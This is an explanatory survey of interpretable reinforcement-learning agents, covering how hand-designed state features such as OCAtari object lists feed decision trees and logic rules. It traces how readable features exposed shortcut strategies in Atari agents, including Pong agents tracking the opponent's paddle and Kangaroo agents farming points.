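# Hand-designed state features in interpretable agents and what they can hide

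## What is an interpretable agent, and what does it take as its input?

An interpretable agent is a computer program that makes a series of decisions by a procedure that a person can read and follow. The procedure may be a decision tree, a few lines of code, a formula or a set of logic rules. Such agents play video games, balance poles, land simulated spacecraft and schedule jobs. Most come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Reinforcement learning usually produces a large neural network, which looks to a person like a mass of numbers. Researchers build interpretable agents so that they can inspect an agent before deploying it.

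### Agents, rewards and policies

In the video game Pong, two players each slide a paddle up and down at their own edge of the screen and try to hit a ball past the other. The agent is the program that controls one paddle. At every step it receives a state, which is a description of the current situation, and picks an action (up, down or stay). The game then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a number. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) gave their agent +1 for each point it won and −1 for each point it lost over 21 rounds, so a perfect game is worth 21.

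A policy, written π, assigns an action to every state. Researchers compare policies by adding up the rewards each one collects, counting later rewards for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, usually a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won immediately. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total, V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. Q(s, a) is the same expected total when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. Learning means searching for a policy with a high value.

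The reward in Pong depends only on points. A policy that wins in an unintended way, such as by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, scores the same 21 points as one that plays as its designers intended. This is a large part of why people want to read a policy as well as measure its score.

### Decision rules that people can read

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its domain, that make it easier for people to understand. For agents, the constraint usually falls on the form of the decision rule. The most popular form is the decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. A tree for Pong could be this short:

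```
if ball_height > paddle_height + 2: move up
else if ball_height < paddle_height - 2: move down
else: stay
```

Anyone can run these three lines in their head. The heights are measured from the bottom of the screen, and the margin of 2 stops the paddle from jittering. A standard tree compares one variable with one fixed number at a time. To compare two heights, a designer either allows tests on weighted sums of variables, which makes the tree "oblique", or adds the difference between the heights as a variable.

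Real trees are often much bigger. Bastani and colleagues needed 3 nodes to balance a pole on a moving cart, 769 to play Pong perfectly and 9,757 to make a simulated two-legged robot run. A tree with 769 nodes is hard to read as a whole, although any single decision follows just one path from top to bottom.

A formula computes a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock itself out of a valley. The first of the three actions has the score 0.969·s[0] − 30.830·s[1] + 0.575, where s[0] and s[1] are the two numbers that describe the state.

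Programs can combine tests and formulas, and they become hard to follow as they grow. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling problems, limits their depth to four for that reason. Logic rules use predicates, which are named true-or-false statements about objects, as in "move up if above(ball, paddle)". Such a rule can apply to any objects that fit it, so it may carry over to scenes with more objects than the agent met in training. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that has this advantage but needs heavy computation, because it applies every possible rule during training.

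### Distillation

Learning a tree or a program directly is difficult. Training improves a neural network through many tiny adjustments, but a tree changes in jumps, because a new test near the top affects which inputs reach the tests below it. Glanois and colleagues found that most direct methods with a fully interpretable policy had solved only small toy problems. Many researchers therefore use distillation instead, training a simple decision rule to imitate a neural network that already performs the task.

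1. Train a neural network by ordinary reinforcement learning until it scores well.
2. Let the network play, and record every state together with the action it took there.
3. Fit a decision tree to this record, exactly as one would fit a tree to any table of labelled examples.
4. Let the tree play. Its mistakes lead to states that the network never reached, so compute the network's action in each of those states and add the new pairs to the record.
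5. Fit a fresh tree to the longer record, go back to step 4, and after a set number of rounds keep the best tree.

Stopping after step 3 is called "behaviour cloning", and running the full loop is called DAgger. Kohler and colleagues fitted roughly 40,000 small policies to trained networks. They compared the two methods on classic control tasks and simulated robots, and DAgger produced better imitations.

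VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, also weights each recorded state by V(s) − min Q(s, a), the gap between the value of the network's own play and the value of the worst available action. In Pong, this gap is large when a wrong move loses the point, and small when the ball is far away and any move will do, so that an error by the tree matters little. The weighting reduced the smallest tree with a perfect score from 7,967 nodes to 769.

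In that experiment, the network that VIPER imitated took images as its input, while the tree took a short list of numbers about the ball and the agent's own paddle. So the distillation replaced both the network with a tree and the pixels with a few chosen quantities.

### The two halves of a policy

It helps to write the two replacements separately. The whole path from state to action is

π(s) = ρ(φ(s)),

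where φ turns the full state into a smaller description and ρ, the decision rule, turns that description into an action.

In Pong, the agent's raw observation is a grid of coloured pixels. (Agents usually get the last few frames together, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving.) φ locates the ball's pixels and returns the ball's height, say 120, then does the same for the agent's paddle and returns 95. ρ receives the pair (120, 95), checks whether 120 is greater than 95 + 2, and outputs "up". The three-line tree above is only ρ, which runs after φ has located the ball and paddle.

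Each of the two numbers is a feature, a named variable that describes the state. The program or network that computes them is the extractor, which may work from pixels or read the values directly from the game simulator's memory. The function φ as a whole is called a state abstraction because it discards information about the state. Suppose two screens both have the ball at height 120 and the paddle at 95, but the ball is about to reach the paddle in one and has just left it in the other. φ gives the same output for both. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then π(s₁) = π(s₂), whatever ρ we choose. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) describe agents in these terms in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, with yes-or-no features such as "is the paddle's location above 0?". With k such features, φ sorts all possible states into at most 2ᵏ groups (1,024 for ten features), and the agent must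 act the same way throughout each group.

Without φ, the tree would have to be fitted to raw pixels, and its tests would be hard to interpret. Rudin and colleagues distinguish tables, in which each column means something by itself (age, number of past strokes), from raw data such as images, in which a single pixel is not useful alone. A test like "pixel 4,812 is brighter than 0.5" is short and exact, but it doesn't help a reader understand the agent's decision.

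Designers of game-playing agents often have φ produce an object-centric state, which is a list of the objects on the screen with properties such as type, position and size. Kohler and colleagues used object-centric versions of the Atari games instead of pixels, which reduced the state in Pong to 20 numbers. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide φ into two stages. An object extractor lists the objects, and a relation extractor then computes quantities such as the distance between two of them. Their ρ begins as a small neural network, which they distil into a tree. They assume that a trained object extractor is available and concentrate on the stages after it.

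The "concept bottleneck" in their title is a design from image classification in which the output can depend on the input only through a layer of features that people have named. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as f(g(x)). In their main example, x is an x-ray of a knee, g maps it to ten clinical variables such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and f maps those variables to a grade of arthritis. An agent of the form ρ(φ(s)) with named features has the same structure, but outputs actions instead of grades. The design also lets people correct individual features. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that value, and the model recomputes the grade.

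Koh and colleagues separate their method from older feature engineering, in which a programmer writes the function that computes each feature. In a concept bottleneck model, a network learns that function, g, from examples that people have labelled, so a feature matches its name only as well as the training made it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) distinguishes hard bottlenecks, which pass a yes or no for each concept, from soft ones, which pass a probability such as 0.83. With a soft bottleneck, the network can use the decimals to carry information that the concept's name does not cover.

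### What counts as interpretable

Glanois and colleagues argue that interpretable reinforcement learning needs interpretable inputs, interpretable models of the environment and the task, and interpretable decision-making. The inputs include both what the agent receives and how it processes it. The models describe how actions change the state and which outcomes are preferable. Glanois and colleagues put the inputs first because they think a person has to understand them to understand the decisions that follow.

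They also borrow two terms that show how a model can meet some of the requirements but not others. A model is simulatable if a human could carry out its computation. It is decomposable if every part, including its inputs, makes intuitive sense. A small tree that uses complicated, heavily engineered features is simulatable but not decomposable. In 2021, they judged that few if any deep reinforcement learning methods with inputs as large as images met all three requirements.

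Most claims that an agent is interpretable concern only the third, decision-making. Glanois and colleagues point out that earlier surveys concentrated on it, and it is the core of their own survey too. The same emphasis appears in how interpretability is measured. Kohler and colleagues rewrite each policy as plain Python, then score its interpretability by the time it takes to compute an action and its size in bytes. These are sensible measures for comparing a tree with a formula on the same inputs, but they measure ρ and don't account for what the inputs mean.

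Their Mountain Car formula shows how much that leaves out. As printed, it is arithmetic on s[0] and s[1]. A reader has to look up the task to learn that s[0] is the car's position, that s[1] is its velocity (negative when the car rolls left) and that the first action is a push to the left. The large negative coefficient on s[1] then makes sense, because moving left raises the score for pushing left, so the car builds up its swing. The formula's length and running time would be the same whatever s[1] stood for.

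*ReShap* (2026) produces decision trees for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and for two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. The LunarLander trees test position, velocity, angle and whether a leg is touching the ground, and a newcomer can follow them. The Atari trees test F₁ to F₁₆, sixteen outputs of a neural network. The published drawings cut both kinds of tree to a depth of three, so depth cannot explain the difference in readability. Although a LunarLander tree is clear, it shows nothing that its eight input variables omit. Which part of such an agent makes it readable, and what can its reader not see?

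## Where do the features come from in published agents?

In almost every published interpretable agent, people fixed the features before learning began. Some designers wrote a list of features for one game. Others used the variables that a simulator outputs, or wrote an extractor that turns a game's memory into a list of objects. The learning algorithm then searched for a decision rule that uses those features.

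### Symbolic inputs, from toy blocks to racing cars

The use of hand-designed state features is older than deep learning. Relational reinforcement learning, which Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens set out in 2001, describes a state as a set of facts such as on(a, b), meaning that block a lies on block b. Its standard test was a toy world of stackable blocks. The simulator already tracked these facts, so no one had to extract them from images. In object-oriented reinforcement learning, which followed later in the decade, designers specify classes of objects (such as taxis, walls and passengers), the attributes of each class and the possible relations between objects. The agent then learns how its actions change the objects.

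In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to agents that learn from a neural network. Their method, PIRL, searches for a short program that imitates a trained network. They tested it mainly on driving a car in the racing simulator TORCS. TORCS offers up to 89 sensor readings and an optional camera image, and they used 29 of the readings. The program therefore received features such as TrackPos, the car's position relative to the middle of the track, already measured and named.

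They also supplied an outline of the program, which they call a sketch. It restricts the search to programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard engineering tool that corrects a quantity according to its present error, its accumulated error and how fast that error is changing. The search fills in the conditions and the constants. The acceleration program it found uses only two of the 29 sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the track's axis, the program pushes the engine speed towards 0.44, and otherwise towards 0.40, all on the simulator's own scales.

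Without the sketch, the search found no program that could finish a race within twelve hours. With it, the program lapped the easier of two tracks in about 62 seconds, against 54 for the neural network, and it also completed laps on four tracks that it had never met, where the network crashed. The network had the same sensors, so the features alone can't explain that difference. They do set a limit, though. Verma and colleagues blocked the program's two sensors at random. When the readings went missing half of the time, the car covered 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, and at 90% it covered 200. (The network managed 21 and 17.)

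VIPER's Pong tree needed a list that no simulator offered. Bastani and colleagues extracted it from the game's images:

- the ball's horizontal and vertical position, and its velocity in both directions
- the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk of the agent's own paddle, jerk being the rate at which acceleration changes

Bastani and colleagues call this a seven-dimensional state, although the list has eight entries. It omits the opponent's paddle, so the tree cannot use that information, although the image-based network it imitates could. They do not explain why the state includes the jerk of one paddle but not the position of the other. In a footnote, they say they consider symbolic inputs reasonable for safety-critical systems, and point out that most formal proofs about an agent need a symbolic model of its environment anyway.

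### OCAtari: from 128 bytes to a list of objects

Writing a list of features by hand for dozens of games is slow, and most of the recent agents for Atari games borrow one. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes the library that supplies it. Quentin Delfosse is also the first author of the papers on SCoBots and NUDGE, two agents that use the library.

The Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of working memory, and the emulator lets a program read them. The bytes are hard to interpret. A single one may hold an object's type, its orientation and an offset all at once, and in the platform game Kangaroo the memory stores the player's height as a category instead of a number of pixels. The OCAtari team decoded the games in three stages:

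1. They wrote a slow extractor that finds objects on the screen by colour. In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the scores are the same orange, so the extractor also uses the region of the screen in which each can appear.
2. They let people, random agents and trained networks play while this extractor tracked the objects, and looked for bytes whose values rose and fell with the objects' positions. They also changed single bytes and watched what moved on the screen.
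3. For each game, they wrote code that converts the relevant bytes into a list of objects.

The memory reader runs about 50 times faster than the colour extractor and covered 44 games at publication. Every object has a category, position, size and colour, and a few have extra properties such as orientation or value. Delfosse and colleagues list only what they count as objects, the "small elements (relative to the agent) with which it can interact". This excludes the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, whose layout is not in the console's memory. They considered hard-coding the maze, but write that they had not yet found a suitable way to represent it.

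The accuracy of the list is usually measured by F1, a score that combines missed objects with false detections and has a maximum of 100. Over seven games, the memory reader averaged 93.9, while two neural networks that learn to find objects without labels, SPOC and SPACE, averaged 77.3 and 31.5. But the memory reader's score measures its agreement with the colour extractor, which is also a hand-written program. An object counted as correct if the two programs agreed to within five pixels.

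In Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts blink and objects sometimes cover each other. The colour extractor finds only the objects visible in a given frame, while the memory reader still lists the hidden ones. An agent that uses the memory reader can therefore have information that a human player looking at the same frame does not.

### SCoBots, from memory to tree

SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), introduced by Delfosse and colleagues, are the clearest case to trace in full because their paper lists every feature. Each object's properties are its class (such as "ball"), its coordinates now and one step earlier, its height and width, its most common colour, and its orientation.

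A fixed set of functions then computes relations and motion from these properties:

- the straight-line distance between two objects, and the signed distance along each axis
- an object's speed and its velocity
- the point where one object's path meets the line of another
- the centre of the shortest line between two objects
- the name of an object's colour

(The appendix's list leaves out height and width, and adds a filter that keeps only the objects nearest to the player.) The functions are ordinary code, and learning never changes them.

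In the game Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags. The memory reader returns the positions of the player and the flags. The functions turn these into numbers, including the signed horizontal distance from the player to the left flag. Each number goes into a fixed slot in a long vector. A small neural network with two layers of 64 units learns to play from this vector over 20 million frames. VIPER then distils the network into a decision tree. On one path through the tree, the agent moves right because the distance to the left flag is greater than 15 pixels.

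On nine Atari games, the SCoBots trees scored about as well as networks that learned from pixels, or better. Applying every function to every pair of objects produces many features, so before training these agents, Delfosse and colleagues also removed those they considered unimportant for each game. They dropped colours and straight-line distances in all nine games. They kept the path feature only in Tennis, the centre feature only in Skiing, and signed distances in every game except Seaquest. In Pong they removed the opponent's paddle because the unpruned agent had relied on it instead of the ball.

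Pruning the feature list makes the trees easier to read and saves a lot of computing. It cut an agent's training time from over 21 hours to six on Kangaroo, and from 25 hours to nine on Seaquest.

### What happens when the extractor makes mistakes?

OCAtari gives SCoBots nearly perfect object lists, which a camera or a learned extractor would not provide. To imitate a worse extractor, Delfosse and colleagues made OCAtari miss objects with 5% probability and added random error with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to each coordinate. The agents learned comparable policies on every game except Kangaroo.

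This is encouraging, but the test used the neural networks from before distillation, not the decision trees. A tree may well be more fragile, because its action changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the left flag in Skiing is 12 pixels away, and the tree should move right only when the distance exceeds 15. The positions of player and flag each have an error of 3 pixels. If the errors are independent, the distance has an error of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 pixels, so the measured distance would exceed 15 and send the tree down the wrong branch in about 24% of frames. A network can respond more gradually near the threshold, and the networks in this test had trained with the noise.

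Real extractors also mislabel objects. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) describes the first SCoBot with a learned extractor. A version of SPACE finds the objects, a clustering step sorts them into classes, and a tracker links them from frame to frame. In Skiing, the extractor classified many of the trees as the player. Random errors of a few pixels tend to cancel out over several frames, but a wrong label can persist for as long as the tree is in view.

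Grandien and colleagues then distilled agents for Pong and Boxing into sets of if-then rules. The outcome depended heavily on the game and the set-up:

- In Pong, the best rules that used learned objects scored 14.4 out of 21, almost as much as the 15.0 of the same set-up with OCAtari's objects. The other three set-ups with learned objects all ended below zero, which means that they lost more points than they won.
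- In Boxing, the best rules scored 51.8 with learned objects and 91.2 with OCAtari's.

Even here, people supplied much of φ. The relation functions were the same hand-written ones, and a filter specified for the extractor the areas of the screen where the relevant objects could appear.

### Logic agents and their vocabulary

Agents that use logic rules need predicates, and each predicate needs a grounding, the computation that determines when it counts as true. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) presents NUDGE, which uses rules such as "go right if the agent does not have the key and the key is on the agent's right." Predicates in NUDGE can have probabilities instead of being simply true or false. For example, the grounding of closeby computes the distance between two objects from their positions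 and returns a probability, such as 0.3.

NUDGE starts with very general rules, such as "jump if there is an agent and an enemy". It adds one condition at a time and keeps the rules whose actions agree best with those of a trained neural network. It then learns a weight for each remaining rule. It can only add conditions from the vocabulary its designers supplied. This restriction is deliberate, because some earlier logic learners could invent predicates that had no given meaning, which Delfosse and colleagues say made policies hard to interpret.

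A well-chosen vocabulary makes an agent easy to adapt. In the team's game 3Fishes, the agent controls a fish that has to eat a smaller fish and avoid a bigger one. In a variant, which fish to eat depends on colour instead of size. Replacing the "is bigger" predicate with "has the same colour" was enough for NUDGE to score 3.26 in the variant, while an unchanged neural network scored −0.37. The edit was simple because a colour predicate was already available. The team had also designed or adapted all three of its logic games, so the vocabulary and the tasks suited each other.

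Some of the readability comes from labels written by hand. NUDGE numbers its action rules, as in right⁽¹⁾ and right⁽²⁾. For clarity, Delfosse and colleagues relabelled each rule with the purpose they saw in it, such as "right, to the key". The rule's conditions support this reading, but the stated purpose is a human interpretation.

NUDGE can fully approximate a network only if its language is expressive enough. BlendRL, published by Shindo and colleagues in 2024, addresses this problem. Delfosse and colleagues' SCoBots paper describes it as a mixture of a symbolic and a neural policy for tasks where the necessary concepts may not be available. The symbolic half still depends on given predicates, but the neural half can respond to things that have no predicate, so the agent's rules describe only part of its policy.

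### Have newer agents dropped the assumption?

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) introduce INTERPRETER, which distils a network into a Python program within minutes. They list doing this "without human priors" as a contribution, but the programs for Atari games take their input from OCAtari, whose design involved human decisions.

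SCoBots and NUDGE need people to write distance functions or predicates, while INTERPRETER automatically computes the difference between every pair of features, and the tree selects the useful ones. This removes the hand-written second stage of φ but keeps the first stage, the list of objects.

INTERPRETER also shortens the feature list automatically by dropping every feature that stays constant during play. In Seaquest, this reduces 172 features to 54. This makes the programs smaller, but it can also hide what they depend on. The ladders in Kangaroo never move, so their coordinates are dropped from the input. The tree can still learn to climb at the right place, because the ladder's position becomes a fixed threshold for the player's position. A reader then sees a test such as "player.x < 130" with no mention of a ladder.

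Work from 2025 and 2026 largely follows this pattern. The large 2025 comparison by Kohler and colleagues used object lists and simulator variables, and Raman and colleagues select among named features. *ReShap* learns the features for its Atari games, but those features have no names, so the only readable features in these examples are the ones people supplied.

### How openly do the authors say so?

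The table lists what each team supplied and how it describes that choice.

| Agent | Features | Source of the features | What the authors say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIRL, Verma and colleagues | 29 car sensors, such as engine speed and track position | The racing simulator; the authors added a program sketch | The conclusion notes that they tested only environments with symbolic inputs |
| VIPER for Pong, Bastani and colleagues | Motion of the ball and of the agent's own paddle | The authors' own list, extracted from images | The abstract mentions the symbolic state; a footnote defends it |
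| NUDGE, Delfosse and colleagues | Predicates such as type, closeby and on_right | The designers' vocabulary, applied to objects from OCAtari or from the authors' own games | The limitations say that the language must be expressive enough |
| SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues | Object properties, distances, speeds and other relations | OCAtari, hand-written functions and pruning for each game | They state that they assume an object extractor; the limitations discuss OCAtari and mazes |
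| INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues | Object coordinates and the differences between them | OCAtari for Atari games; simulator variables elsewhere | They claim "without human priors"; the limitations concede that the agent cannot use what the state omits |
| SCoBots with learned objects, Grandien and colleagues | Relations between detected objects | A learned extractor, followed by hand-written functions | They call it unfair to compare agents that get object lists with agents that get pixels |

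All six teams disclose the assumption, several of them in a section headed "Limitations". But only Bastani and colleagues and Grandien and colleagues mention it in their abstracts.

The complaint about unfair comparisons applies to some results more than to others. In NUDGE's own logic games, the competing neural networks also received object lists. Delfosse and colleagues mainly compared SCoBots with networks that learned from pixels, but they also report results for a network that used the same objects as SCoBots.

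The papers give much less explanation of why a particular list is the right one. Verma and colleagues do not explain why they took 29 sensors out of 89, and Bastani and colleagues do not explain why their list leaves out the opponent. Kohler and colleagues write that identifying the features a task requires is generally difficult, and they offer no test for it. The SCoBots team went furthest by training agents both with and without its own pruning. In Pong, the tree that exposed the reliance on the opponent's paddle came from the agent with the longer list.

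## What did readable features reveal about agents that play Pong?

Before 2024, nobody had reported that Pong agents rely on the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues traced the path the unpruned SCoBots decision tree took in an ordinary moment of play and found that the agent was largely ignoring the ball and basing its action on the vertical distance between the two paddles.

This odd strategy works because the game's code moves the opponent's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, with a small delay. The paddle's height therefore closely follows the ball's, so an agent that stays level with the opponent is usually level with the ball too.

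### How closely does the opponent follow the ball?

Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which equals 1 when two quantities rise together along an exact straight line, was 0.996. The Spearman and Kendall correlations, which are based on rank order, were 0.995 and 0.964.

A rough calculation shows why the opponent's paddle is a good enough guide to the ball's height for the agent to return the ball. With a Pearson correlation of 0.996, the typical error in estimating the ball's height from the paddle is √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 9% of the height's standard deviation. Heights in the game run from 34 to 190 pixels. If the ball is equally likely to be at any of them, the standard deviation is 156/√12 ≈ 45 pixels, so the typical error is about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so its centre can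 be 8 pixels off and still return the ball.

The opponent's paddle may even be a better signal than the ball, which flickers on the screen. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that SCoBots relied on the paddle for this reason. The explanation fits agents that take pixels as input better than it fits SCoBots, whose memory reader can list objects that are missing from a given frame.

### Why importance maps looked reassuring

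Researchers often inspect pixel-based agents with importance maps, which colour each part of an image by how strongly it affects the network's output. Delfosse and colleagues made such maps for Pong agents trained with PPO and DQN, two standard learning algorithms. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the agent tracks the ball, positions its own paddle and aims past the opponent.

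The importance maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as relevant. But an importance map shows which pixels matter, not how the network uses them. It would highlight the same three objects whether the agent was aiming past the opponent or copying the opponent's height. The tree's test was more specific because it identified two objects and the quantity computed from them.

But the tree described only one agent. To test whether other agents used the same shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues changed the game in two ways. In "NoEnemy", the opponent plays as usual but is invisible, and in "LazyEnemy", it stops moving once it has returned the ball. When they hid the opponent but left the ball visible, both the pixel-based agents and the SCoBots with the full feature list fell to the level of random play, which in Pong means losing almost every point.

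The two tests support slightly different conclusions. Making the opponent invisible produces images unlike any in training, and a network might fail for that reason alone. LazyEnemy keeps every object on the screen and breaks only the link between the opponent and the ball.

### Two ways to repair the agent

The first repair was to delete the opponent from the list of objects and retrain the agent. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the agent with the full list, and it could play against an invisible opponent. It won points with steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. The repair is certain to work against this particular shortcut because φ now omits the opponent, so hiding the opponent leaves φ(s) unchanged and the agent acts exactly as before.

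The second repair kept the features and changed the reward. Delfosse and colleagues originally wanted to speed up learning, because beginners rarely score. A winning shot usually has to come off the outer three pixels of the paddle, and a random agent needed 2,230 steps on average to score. They added a reward for keeping the paddle near the ball's height, which brought a winning shot about every 820 steps. They also observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent, though they give no scores for this. This is a weaker guarantee than deletion because the decision rule can still use the opponent's height, so someone would have to check each new agent.

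The faulty and repaired agents get almost the same ordinary score, so that score could not have prompted either repair. The repairs depended on someone knowing that the ball is what matters in Pong.

### Kangaroo, where the fault was in the reward

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys hold her joey captive. She can also earn points by punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The agents responded to the monkeys because punching them earned points, not because any feature was misleading. Deleting the monkeys from the feature list would have left the agents unable to avoid them.

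The fix was an extra reward for progress towards the joey. It rewards the agent for moving left on some floors and right on the others, following the zigzag route to the top, and adds a smaller reward for moving up. With this extra reward, SCoBots completed the level every time.

Delfosse and colleagues explain the original behaviour by saying that punching earns more in total than climbing. Their scores only partly support this. The repaired agents averaged 4,050 points and the unrepaired ones 2,777, so at this stage of training climbing was associated with a higher score. The unrepaired agents may have found an easy source of points before they found the way up. Agents with ten times as much training, discussed below, give stronger evidence for the original explanation.

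Changing a reward can also create a new fault. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent based on its horizontal distances to the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags. They then added a reward for speed.

### HackAtari: simpler versions of familiar games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on modified versions of Pong and many other Atari games. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 task variations for over 33 games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory during play. For the lazy opponent in Pong, it reads the byte that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, HackAtari overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value.

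Most of the variations are meant to make a game easier, or at least no harder. An agent that fails on a harder version may just lack skill, but one that fails on an easier version probably depended on something other than what the designers intended.

The main experiment covered 17 games and 32 variations (one passage gives 30). Blüml and colleagues took agents trained only on the original game and ran each one for 30 episodes on each version, without further training. The table shows the scores of six pixel-based agents on the two games discussed so far. The Kangaroo variation has no monkeys or coconuts, and the way to the joey is safe.

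| Learning algorithm | Pong | Pong, lazy opponent | Kangaroo | Kangaroo, no danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 9,669 | 19 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 7,456 | 6 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 13,525 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 6,244 | 0 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 14,269 | 15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | 13,588 | 81 |

Five of the six agents collapsed in Pong when the opponent stood still, although every object was visible and a motionless opponent should be easier to beat. IMPALA lost only three points, but it was already among the weaker players. The results were starker in Kangaroo, where agents trained for 200 million frames scored thousands of points in the original game but next to nothing with the monkeys gone, although they could have collected fruit or walked to the joey unharmed.

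Blüml and colleagues checked that the variations were easier by recruiting people online to play 15 of the games. They report 128 participants in the description of the set-up and 134 in the results, and do not explain the difference. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation of it for 15. Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. The human results therefore support calling 13 of the variations simplifications, but the other two are hard to describe that way.

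Performance change is measured relative to what each agent achieved in the original game, after subtracting the score of random play:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M is the agent's score and R is the score from random play in the original game, and M′ and R′ are the corresponding scores in the variation. If random play scores about −20.7 in both versions of Pong, PPO's fall from 18 to −15 is a change of −85%, and IMPALA's fall from 9 to 6 is a change of −10%.

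Over the full set of variations, SCoBots lost 20% of their performance, the smallest drop of any agent tested. The SCoBots decision trees lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 variations that people also played, while IMPALA lost more than half on ten of them. But on most of the variations that changed how a game works rather than how it looks, performance dropped sharply for all the agents that used object lists.

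Some of SCoBots' advantage comes from φ and has little to do with what the agents learned. Repainting the player's character in Boxing cut the PPO agent's score from 99 to −1. An extractor that reads positions from memory returns the same positions whatever the colour, so an agent that uses those positions doesn't have to adapt. If the SCoBots in this study also had pruned feature lists, as the repaired ones did in 2024, people had removed some shortcuts in advance. The measure is also relative. IMPALA lost a larger share of its performance than SCoBots did, but it still averaged above human experts on the variations.

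Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. For Pong and Kangaroo, the variations make a specific explanation convincing. In other games, a drop in score shows that the agent depended on something that changed but doesn't identify it. For example, moving the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, and it is unclear what the network had been using. A readable rule would help most in cases like this.

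### Newer tests with other features and other agents

In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues trained agents on 13 Atari games and compared two ways of describing the same objects. Absolute coordinates give positions measured from a fixed corner of the screen. Relative coordinates give positions and velocities relative to an "anchor" object, usually the one the agent controls. All the agents used neural networks as decision rules, so the comparison tests only the features.

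Hiding the opponent in Pong hurt agents with absolute coordinates, as the earlier work would suggest. The score fell from 18 to −19 for a simple network and from 18 to −20 for a transformer (a network that processes the objects as a set). With relative coordinates, the simple network stayed at 18 and the transformer went from 13 to 14. The opponent was on the list in every case, so agents with relative coordinates could still have copied its height, but they evidently did not need to.

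Derstroff and colleagues do not explain this contrast. An agent may be less likely to learn the shortcut when its features already include the ball's distance from its own paddle. Some of the collapse may also come from how the list represents a missing object. If the object's entries become zeros, the input to an agent with absolute coordinates places the opponent at the edge of the screen. Tests with the lazy opponent would help separate these explanations, but for Pong the team tested only the hidden opponent.

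The pixel-based agent also kept its 17 points when the opponent disappeared, whereas the 2024 pixel-based agents had dropped to random play. The newer agents trained for 40 million frames instead of 20 million and used different training software, and either difference could explain the result. Agents that learn from pixels therefore do not always come to depend on seeing the opponent. It is unknown whether the newer agents would also cope with a lazy opponent, since a network might rely on the opponent when it is visible and on the ball when it is not.

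Across ten games with one HackAtari variation each, the simple network lost 62% of its performance with absolute coordinates and 7% with relative ones. The transformer lost 30% with absolute coordinates and 4% with relative ones, and the pixel-based agent lost 7%. Most of these variations differ from the ones people played in 2025, so the studies' percentages are not comparable. Both kinds of coordinates are readable, and a designer might choose between them without much thought.

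Relative coordinates still depend on human judgement, because someone has to choose the anchor. In Tag, a simple chasing game the team built, the transformer caught its target 22.4 times per episode when the anchor was the player and 0.7 times when it was an irrelevant moving object.

HackAtari can only alter what the console keeps in memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) removes this limitation by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch, with editable rules and built-in object lists. In its version of Kangaroo, researchers can penalise the agent for punching or move the ladders, whose positions are not in the original console's memory. Moving the ladders lets researchers test trees like those of INTERPRETER, in which a fixed threshold can stand in for a ladder that never moved during training.

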